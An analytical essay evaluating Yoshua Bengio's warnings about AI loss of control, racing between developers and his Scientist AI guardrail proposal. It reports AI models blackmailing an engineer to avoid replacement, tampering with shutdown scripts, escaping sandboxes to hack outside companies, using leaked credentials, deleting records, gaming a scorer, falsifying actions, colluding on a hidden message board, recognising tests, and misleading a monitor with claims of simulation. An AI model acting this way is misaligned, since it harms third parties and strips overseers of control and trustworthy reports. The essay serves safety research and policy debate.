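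A cyberattack could kill faster at a site that holds something dangerous. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which did not involve hacking, killed thousands of people. In 2017 hackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, but the plant shut itself down and nobody was hurt. Such plants have mechanical protections that software cannot switch off. A hacker could also steal a pathogen design or the weights of a restricted model, in which case the cyberattack would be a step towards a biological weapon.

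The evidence therefore supports a warning of mass disruption much better than one of mass destruction. Bengio seems to accept a similar distinction. In September 2026, he told the news agency AFP that the destruction of humanity was "an extreme" and that even the shutdown of a banking system would be "very, very serious", The Korea Times reported.

### The blackmail experiment

In January, Bengio supported his warning about loss of control with an experiment that Anthropic first described in May 2025, in its safety assessment of Claude Opus 4. Testers gave the model the role of an assistant at an invented company and let it read the company's emails. The emails revealed that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to expose the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs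 even when the emails said that the new system shared its values and was more capable.

A month later Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several developers. In a similar fictional scenario, with an executive in place of the engineer, models from five companies resorted to blackmail in most runs. The rate was 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

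The obvious objection is that the testers contrived the situation. They put the affair and the replacement together in a few emails and left the model few other ways to keep its place. In the May version they did this deliberately, and they noted that the model tended to use milder methods, such as pleading with managers, when it had them. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute compared studies of this sort to the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which scientists read too much into striking anecdotes. On this view, the model was continuing a familiar kind of story.

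Anthropic had some evidence that Claude Opus 4 was not merely playing along with a test. In one version of the experiment, the model chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. If it had been playing along, the second figure should have been higher than the first. This comparison relies on taking the model's written reasoning at face value, though, which Anthropic later found to be unreliable.

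A 96% rate of blackmail in a scenario designed to produce it is also almost no guide to the rate in ordinary offices. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such case in real use. In January 2026, the experiment was therefore good evidence that models were capable of blackmail, but it gave little reason to expect it in ordinary use.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandboxes and into the systems of a real company, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises in which each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

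OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had started to communicate through a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. In under a week, they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

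Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took complete control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into OpenAI's systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

The agents attacked Hugging Face to help them pass a test. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags they had to hand in without solving the exercises, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check their methods and disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly looking for clues about how to fool this scorer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026)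 puts more weight on their search for solutions to the exercises. The attack was unnecessary in either case, because the scorer in OpenAI's version of the test did not check methods, and an agent could have passed by handing in the flag it already had.

OpenAI names four causes: the agents practised reward hacking (here, cheating on the exercises), persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board during the attack. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI said that it had trained the main model to be "highly persistent and diligent in its work". Customers want persistence in an agent, but it is dangerous when the only remaining options are forbidden.

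Some agents refused. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical" and left. Another stopped because it had no authority to attack an outside company, but it treated a fellow agent's "GO" on the board as permission and carried on. A group of agents can therefore be less safe than its members. For the same reason, OpenAI warns in its technical report that criminals and hostile states may adopt such groups, which would combine misuse with loss of control.

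Wijk and colleagues describe the limits of their investigation at length. They had six days at OpenAI, the company chose the period they could study, and there was far too much material to read. They relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model was one of the two that had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. At least 7% of the transcripts also contained actions that the agents had falsified, though the falsifications the investigators found were small tests.

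### Other incidents and Anthropic's explanation

Axios reported that in the weeks after the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic and Meta said their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during pre-release tests.

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. It had reported three incidents by the end of July and found a fourth in August. In all four, a Claude model was doing a hacking exercise built by the same outside partner. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it access, and it broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic published a detailed assessment in September.

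- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library from which most users of the programming language Python install software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, probably all belonging to security companies that scan new packages, and the model used one company's leaked credentials to enter its database. The library removed the package within an hour.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, although it had recognised that the company was real.
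- An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts, but stopped when it realised that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

In July, Anthropic blamed operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September, it had decided that it had trusted these statements too much. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged that the systems were real about 1% of the time. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and it uses the term "recklessness" for the readiness to cause harm for a narrow task.

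Another experiment suggests that the recklessness builds up as a model works. The researchers replayed the transcript with a reminder to leave other people's systems alone. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three turns of its own work came in between. The other models showed the same pattern.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goals beyond the assigned exercise. It searched some 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found none as severe, although most of those tasks would have offered little opportunity for such behavior. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 scenario, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic could not find a single cause in Mythos 5's training.

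Sceptics have pointed out that the models hacked because people had told them to. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst who paraphrased the disclosure as a boast. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a blog post for the security company Sophos, McKerchar sees the breaches mainly as failures of containment. The way the tests were set up partly supports the objection, since none of Anthropic's prompts said which systems were off limits and the tests ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI likewise found that its usual set-up for ChatGPT made agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in a similar test.

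But containment failed because people made ordinary mistakes, and they will make more. OpenAI's instructions had also been clear about the permitted method. Containment failures are not the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 still took unauthorised actions when the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access in its own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

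### Why an agent might resist being stopped

None of these agents hacked anyone to avoid being switched off, so the incidents do not directly confirm Bengio's claim about self-preservation. They do help in judging his two explanations for it, that models learn self-preservation by imitating people and that staying switched on is useful for almost any goal.

Researchers call the usefulness argument instrumental convergence. Suppose a task has a 90% chance of getting done if an agent keeps running and a 10% chance if it stops. An agent that cares only about the task gains 80 percentage points by running, but gains nothing if a replacement would do the job equally well. The 84% result from May 2025 fits this argument poorly. The emails said that the replacement shared the model's values and was more capable, so a model that cared only about its goals should have welcomed it. Imitation fits the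 result better, because people resent being replaced even by someone good.

The behavior of the Hugging Face agents fits the usefulness argument better than the idea that AI copies a wish to survive from people. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs, and some crashed or ended their runs to gather information for the group. Other agents recruited those that had little budget left or had already spoiled their chance of a pass. A wish to survive copied from people should have made them reluctant. Under the usefulness argument, an agent has little reason to continue a run that can no longer succeed. Even this comparison is loose, though, because the end of a run may not be much like death for a model with thousands of other copies.

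A rival explanation is that a model might be imitating fictional computers, which have resisted being switched off in novels and films for decades. It would then have no lasting drive to avoid shutdown, and the behaviour would vanish in a less dramatic scenario. Some apparent resistance may also come from unclear instructions. In 2025 Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind re-examined an experiment by Palisade Research in which models had tampered with a shutdown script so that they could finish a set of problems. When they told the models explicitly that the shutdown took priority, the tampering stopped. Palisade later reported that some models still resisted under clearer instructions, so ambiguity does not explain every case.

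Anthropic's reminder experiment suggests an even simpler explanation, which is that a model deep in a task tends to keep doing what it has been doing. An order to stop could lose its effect as the reminder did, even if the system has no goal of surviving. Better training might fix the problem if this is the main cause, and OpenAI now rewards its models for stopping safely when a task is impossible. But if Bengio's usefulness argument identifies the main cause, the problem will return in any system that pursues goals competently, even one trained to be polite.

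### "Losing control"

Bengio gave his interview to AFP on 15 September 2026, about a week before his speech to the UN Security Council. Employees of large AI companies had been resigning with public warnings. In the full quotation, Bengio said AI companies had good reason to warn that "this is going too fast, that we're losing control". The headline and opening line attribute the words "losing control" to Bengio himself. He clearly agreed with the warning, and added that people like him had expected this for a long time. He considered autonomous action the central threat, and worried about agents that could get past security and "enter any company". He also expected agents to become good at forming personal connections with people and persuading them to act against the common interest.

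By the definition used here, the Hugging Face breach met the first condition for a loss of control because the agents broke their instructions. It met the second only until OpenAI noticed the agents and could stop them. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, but OpenAI's security alert did not come until 19 July, eleven days after the agents set up their main message board. An OpenAI team had seen agents using an earlier board in late May, but the people who later led the response did not understand what that meant. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's results are a reason for caution about such monitors. When Anthropic ran one of its own on the Mythos 5 transcript, the model's insistent statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to the same conclusion.

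## Whether AI development is outpacing its safeguards

Bengio's complaint at Davos that AI lacks a steering wheel or a brake was partly about speed. Two weeks later, before the launch of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, he told Transformer that "the pace of advances is still much greater than the pace" of managing the risks.

It is hard to check whether AI development is outpacing its safeguards, because nobody measures the two rates in the same unit. OpenAI tracks how well its models predict text, and their prediction error has lately fallen by about 0.16 a year. AISI times how long an expert needs to defeat a safeguard. For biological safeguards, that time rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between systems released six months apart, though an expert could still defeat the later system's safeguards in a day.

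It is more useful to compare each danger with the protection against it. One way is to measure the delay between when a capability appears and when a tested protection is in place. The delay can be close to zero when developers see the danger coming, as when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with biological classifiers already running for its customers. The delay was roughly two months for the OpenAI agents that learned to send each other messages. Staff saw a message board in late May 2026, but OpenAI tightened its monitoring only after the July break-in. A constant delay also becomes more dangerous as progress speeds up. If capabilities advance twice as fast, a two-month delay leaves twice as much new capability without tested protection.

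Another sign is that AISI, an outside tester, has found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, although developing one now takes more work.

### How fast capabilities are improving

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, the average prediction error after pretraining, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity expresses the same measure as e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.7 therefore means a perplexity of about 2, so the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely words.

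Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed these figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity therefore used to shrink by about 2% a year and now shrinks by about 14%. Standard scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to model size and the amount of training, would have suggested a slowdown.

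The sevenfold figure probably exaggerates the change. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum contributor gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research all at once. If so, the company was catching up, and the new rate won't last. The record fits that account fairly well. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He also reports a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though he doubts it.

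OpenAI's models did improve during those flat years, but mostly through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good solutions after pre-training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Loss therefore missed much of the earlier progress, but broader capability indexes do not show the 2026 jump. METR tentatively explains the mismatch by differences in how well models use a long output, which loss does not capture, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

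Those indexes show an earlier speed-up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found it on three of four measures, at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Progress was steady on the fourth measure, which allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools.

METR also examined Anthropic from the inside. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the gain. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. METR's team had not expected so much acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment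 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the investigators found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly.

The Anthropic data can also be read less dramatically. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that a pseudonymous blogger began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Progress at the industry's leading edge did not double in speed twice. Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI, in which case AI systems doing research may have contributed little to its speedup.

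Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had not seen its own progress speed up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the internal capability index had risen steadily. According to Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Kavukcuoglu said the next month that recursive self-improvement was a significant factor in the laboratory's latest gains. The October figures deserve more weight than his interview remark, especially since he was describing his own company's performance.

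The estimates range from no acceleration to a sevenfold one. But Bengio's claim doesn't require acceleration, because steady progress would still outpace safeguards that improved more slowly.

### Why safety is getting harder to measure

The International AI Safety Report is the fullest survey of safeguards. Its 220 pages cover the risks of general-purpose AI, including deepfakes, manipulation, job losses, biological weapons and cyberattacks, but make no specific policy recommendations. The first edition appeared in January 2025, and the team added an update that October because the field was moving too fast for one report a year. Bengio chairs the project, so the report does not independently confirm his views, though more than a hundred other people contributed.

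According to Transformer's account of the 2026 edition, companies have expanded their safety commitments. Bengio cited the espionage campaign that used Claude Code as evidence that this is not enough. He said that AI's usefulness to hackers had grown far faster than anyone's ability to detect and block them. The campaign is a fair example of a protection arriving late, but Anthropic did detect it, and a single case can't show how fast attacks or defenses are improving.

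A more general problem is that models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study in which AI agents examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

The blackmail experiment with Claude Opus 4 shows how badly test recognition could mislead a tester. The model chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs it called real and 6.5% of those it called tests. If those rates stayed the same while the model went from recognising 20% of tests to recognising 80%, the measured blackmail rate would fall from about 45% (0.2 × 6.5% + 0.8 × 55.1%) to about 16%, even though the model had become no safer. Anthropic's newer models acted recklessly in about 30% of simulated runs, down from 80%,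 but some of that drop could also come from better recognition of simulations.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR rates models by how long people take to do the tasks that the models can complete, and it has had to add much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one new task, models had to design a test of AI systems that METR could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

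Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and much of the work of making AI more capable is of that kind. A good deal of safety work, including the design of tests, needs judgement. If AI speeds up capability work more than safety work, the gap between them will widen even if nobody chooses to neglect safety. OpenAI hopes that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher, but its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

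Safeguards have also improved. The clearest evidence is that AISI needs increasing effort to jailbreak models. This evidence is credible because AISI's testers did not build the safeguards and were trying to defeat them. METR has built a monitor that can block an agent's individual actions during tests, and has published the remaining gaps in the case for relying on it. The evidence is therefore more favourable for protections against misuse by customers than for control of the agents themselves, where much of the reported progress comes from developers and from tests that models may recognise.

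### Rules that companies set for themselves

Developers' main answer to the problem is the safety framework, a published set of rules on which tests and protections a model needs before further training or release. Anthropic's framework includes thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI's includes a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. If a model has a specified dangerous capability, the company must have specified protections in place before it continues training or releases the model. This approach does not require measuring capability and safety on a common scale, and a company that strictly followed a good framework could not develop AI faster than its own safeguards.

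The weakness is that the company writes the rules, runs most of the tests and decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. Mowshowitz reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR read Anthropic's framework alongside METR's findings and concluded that the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research.

OpenAI has published unusually specific evidence of what a framework can do. After the Hugging Face breach, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August 2026, it tightened security after early signs that its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold. Over the following week, the computing power devoted to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. But OpenAI found that researchers moved their work to other models, which made up for about 85% of the decline. The framework therefore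 slowed work on Astra-class models much more than it slowed the company's work overall.

### The race as a game

Bengio blames the gap on competition. He said in January that company leaders understand the danger but expect their firms to disappear if they stop. In a simple game with two firms, A and B, both may keep going even when both would prefer to slow down. The numbers are invented and represent profits in billions of dollars.

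If both firms develop AI at the same speed, they share the market and earn 10 each. If only one races, it earns 16 and the slower firm earns 4. Racing also makes an accident more likely, and an accident would drive customers away from the whole industry, so each firm that races lowers both firms' earnings by 2. The table shows A's profit, and B's is the same with the roles reversed.

| What the firms do | A's profit without liability | A's profit with liability |
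|---|---|---|
| Both go slowly | 10 | 10 |
| Only A races | 14 | 9 |
| Only B races | 2 | 2 |
| Both race | 6 | 1 |

Without liability, A does better by racing, whatever B does. It earns 14 instead of 10 if B goes slowly, and 6 instead of 2 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and earn 6 each, although each would earn 10 if both went slowly.

Liability changes this by making a firm pay for harm to outsiders. Suppose each firm that races creates a 5% chance of an accident that costs the public 100. Its expected bill is 5, so the last column shows A's profit minus 5 whenever A races. A and B now each do better by going slowly in every case, even without an agreement.

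The extra profit from racing is always 4 in this game, so liability deters racing only if the expected bill is more than 4. If A could pay at most 60 before going bankrupt, its expected bill would be 3 and it would still race. Compulsory insurance is meant to solve this problem by covering damage that the firm could not pay for itself, at a premium that reflects the risk. But no insurer could pay for the end of humanity, so liability works better for large accidents than for the worst ones.

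A common rule could instead impose a fine for racing. If the fine is 10 and inspectors catch half of all violations, the expected penalty is 5 and both firms go slowly. If inspectors catch only 30%, the expected penalty is 3 and both firms race, so a rule with weak inspection may change nothing.

Real companies have motives other than profit. In his October letter to AI researchers, Bengio wrote that each American company believes it must win because it claims to be the only one that will use AI morally. A firm that really believes this would value winning for more than the money. If that added 2 to the value of racing, racing would be worth 6 to the firm, and an expected bill of 5 would no longer deter it. Fear has the opposite effect. If managers were frightened enough to value racing alone at 9 instead of 14, each firm would go slowly as long as it trusted the other to do the same. A credible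 public promise might then provide the trust they need.

### What the companies and their staff propose

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down on their own. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google and Meta. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps to establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary, and that laboratories should start designing the mechanisms before the government gets involved. That work would matter most if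 the main obstacle is that the companies don't trust one another.

On 24 November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The Hugging Face breach supports this, since OpenAI's agents had escaped from internal tests. The article gives no figure for how many employees share these fears, but the fears are consistent with what the companies have said publicly.

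Six days later OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would move over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Pachocki had suggested perplexity as one of several measures. His proposal resembles a safety framework shared by all the companies, so that none falls behind the others by following it.

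Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing his company's own loss figures. He welcomed common measures but objected to relying on this one. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argues that loss doesn't capture what a model learns through reinforcement learning, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. More reinforcement learning could make matters worse, because it has its own alignment problems, such as reward hacking. A limit on loss would have treated GPT-4o and o3 as equals, which supports his objection.

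In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, three members of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI's development, describe how a perplexity limit could be gamed (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). A model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z, they write. It would assign a probability of zero to any text containing the letter. Because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite too, and it would pass any limit. Auditors would notice such a crude trick, but they might miss a subtler one or disagree about whether an unusual training method counted as cheating.

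Larsen and colleagues also worry about what they call overhang. Researchers at a company that has reached the limit would keep discovering better training methods without using them. If the limit were lifted or a company broke it, capabilities could jump most of the way to where they would have been without it, and a thief could use the stored discoveries at any time. Larsen and colleagues would also like to limit research on training methods. They still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable outside party judges compliance, because a delay gives safety researchers more time and companies could improve a flawed standard once it existed.

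This argument is better than it may seem, given how the companies now behave. Kaplan's objections show that a limit should not rely on loss alone, but they do not show that having no limit is safer. A company could also limit capability test scores or the amount of reinforcement learning. It is harder to say who would decide that safeguards had become adequate, when models are learning to recognise the tests needed to prove it.

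### Bengio's letter and the case for staying

On 8 October 2026, Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He admits that he long played down his colleagues' warnings because he needed to believe that his own work was harmless. He argues that safety efforts inside the companies do not slow the race enough and sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects the claim that America must win because China might otherwise get there first, saying that no company or country is ready to build such AI safely.

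He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic and described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" there. Coxon said people had accepted the race and thought the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. In terms of the game, they were behaving like a firm that takes its rival's choice as given.

Bengio grants that employees have real reasons to stay, above all that they have far more information and resources than the public. METR's investigation of Anthropic supports this, because even investigators with unusual access could not publish most of their best evidence. Someone who leaves also gives up a say in how the company responds to a bad test result, and the colleagues who remain may be less cautious. Employees who stay can still act together, as some did by signing *Pacing the Frontier*.

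Whether an employee should leave depends largely on who would replace them. If the company would hire someone equally careful, leaving does little harm inside the company and adds a researcher outside it. If it would not, one resignation makes the next model slightly less safe and hardly delays it. A mass departure might force companies to slow down, because researchers are scarce, but each employee faces that decision alone, much as each company does. Bengio's advice also serves to recruit for his own organisation, LawZero, which his letter says needs "people like you". That doesn't make him wrong, but someone who works on safety at a company could share all his fears and still reasonably stay.

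People have suspected the companies of a more cynical motive, because a warning that a product may be too powerful also advertises its power. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2025), that he was puzzled that the industry's alarming statements drew so little attention, and that some people even thought them "a form of galaxy brained marketing". The financial incentive has grown since then, now that Anthropic is listed on the stock market.

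A company's warning is harder to explain as advertising when it hurts the company. General talk about extinction does almost no harm. Publishing pretraining losses shows competitors where a company stands, as Pachocki acknowledged, and a common limit would give slower rivals time to catch up. A market leader interested only in sales would be unlikely to request such a limit, though it could suit a company that had fallen behind. The break-ins of 2026 are the hardest to explain as advertising, because they damaged other companies' systems and gave anyone thinking of hiring an agent reason to hesitate.

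## The safeguard Bengio proposes

In his letter, Bengio was recruiting for LawZero, which is trying to build Scientist AI. The name refers to an idealised scientist who wants to understand the world and has no stake in how things turn out. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed three uses for Scientist AI: helping scientists form and test theories, checking what other AI systems are about to do, and helping researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent at all. Checking other systems would supply the brake Bengio found missing.

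### Understanding without acting

Bengio and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goals and affordances (the actions open to a system). A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but cannot move, may be very intelligent and still have no affordances. Scientist AI is meant to have as much intelligence as possible, few affordances and no goals. It would answer each question with a probability and keep no memory of earlier questions, so it could not carry a plan from one answer to the next.

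The predictor could pick up goals by imitating people or by earning rewards for answers that people like. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to prevent this.

To avoid imitation, developers would run all the training text through a program that labels each statement. Direct measurements, proofs and the output of computations count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that somebody said something. For example, it is true that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards, even though the claim itself is false. The predictor then has to infer why someone wrote the claim, and the possible explanations must always include that the claim is true.

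Suppose the predictor gives a new drug a 50% chance of being safe, and the company then writes that it is safe. If the company would write this 95% of the time about a safe drug and 80% of the time about a dangerous one, its statement raises the probability only to 54% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80)). If an independent laboratory then reports good results, which it would do 90% of the time for a safe drug and 10% of the time for a dangerous one, the probability rises to 91%. A model that imitated the company's text would just learn to call the drug safe.

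This distinction could help with a fault that Anthropic found in one of its monitors, which accepted as true Claude Mythos 5's repeated statements that everything was simulated. A Scientist AI would record only that the agent had made these statements and weigh them against the evidence that the systems were real.

To avoid goals that come from rewards, developers would train the predictor on a fixed set of records and never adjust it based on the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence invariance. A forecaster who earns a bonus whenever a forecast comes true has a reason to interfere with events, and training the predictor only to explain old records avoids creating that incentive. Human raters don't score the answers either, so training doesn't reward flattery. The training aims for the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the predictor's starting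 assumptions and the data under the rules of probability.

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of this is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

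The proof takes a few lines of algebra if C is assumed to have a limit. Showing that C and R are small is much harder, and the paper concedes that nobody can compute either in practice. It argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In its example, a predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper calls this figure illustrative, and independence is doubtful here because a predictor that consistently underrated slow psychological harm could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason.

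### The veto rule

When the predictor serves as a guardrail, an AI agent proposes an action *a* in a context *c*, which includes the agent's instructions and what has happened so far. The predictor estimates P(harm | *a*, *c*), the probability of harm if the agent takes that action in that context. If the estimate exceeds a threshold *t* set by people, a separate program blocks the action. The agent can then propose something else, or a simpler system or a person can take over.

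The 2026 version compares the risk of harm if an answer is released with the risk if it is withheld, because some harm might happen anyway. It measures the difference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. A rise from 0.1% to 0.2% and a rise from 10% to about 18% both add roughly 0.69, since each doubles the odds. A small absolute risk can therefore trigger the veto.

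A threshold that seems strict may still allow frequent harm. Suppose an operator's agents take a million permitted actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm. If the actions are independent, the chance of at least one harm each day is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep that chance below 1% a day, the operator would need a threshold of about one in 100 million, and to keep it below 1% a year, about one in 36 billion.

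Most actions would be much safer than the threshold, so 63% is an overestimate for a real system with a one-in-a-million limit. But actions are not always independent, and an agent could split a harmful plan into steps that each look acceptable. Bengio and colleagues therefore set one limit for each answer and another for the whole deployment, and suggest a running risk budget that each release uses part of. They leave the details to future work.

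The threshold also has to depend on how severe the harm is. If an operator accepts an expected loss of B a day from N actions, and each harm costs L, the threshold is B ÷ (N × L). With a daily budget of $1,000 and a million actions, the threshold is one in 100,000 for a harm that costs $100 and one in a trillion for a harm that costs $1 billion.

Nobody could check such small probabilities against experience. An operator that saw no harm in three million similar actions could be about 95% confident that the risk was below one in a million. Confirming a risk below one in 36 billion the same way would take almost 110 billion harmless actions, or about 300 years at a million a day. For the worst harms, people would therefore have to rely on the predictor's reasoning rather than its record.

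### When the true explanation is unknown

The predictor's estimate depends on which theory of the world is true, and several theories may fit the data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. In a vote, the majority could overrule the member who correctly foresees harm. The committee cannot underestimate the risk if it always adopts its most pessimistic estimate, because the correct estimate is among those it considered.

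In the mathematical version, each theory's weight is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the observed data under that theory. Suppose three theories have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the chance that an action does harm is 0.1%, 1% and 40% under them, respectively. The weighted average is about 4.4%, so a threshold of 5% would let the action through, but the cautious rule uses the 40% and blocks it.

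Almost any action would lead to disaster under some conceivable theory, so the rule has to leave out the least plausible theories. It ranks theories from highest to lowest weight and keeps a theory only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The rule keeps the 10% theory if α is 0.05 but excludes it if α is 0.2.

Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest estimate among the remaining theories is at least as high as the true risk at every step. This holds if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory. For a prior probability of 1% and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), α must be below 0.0005.

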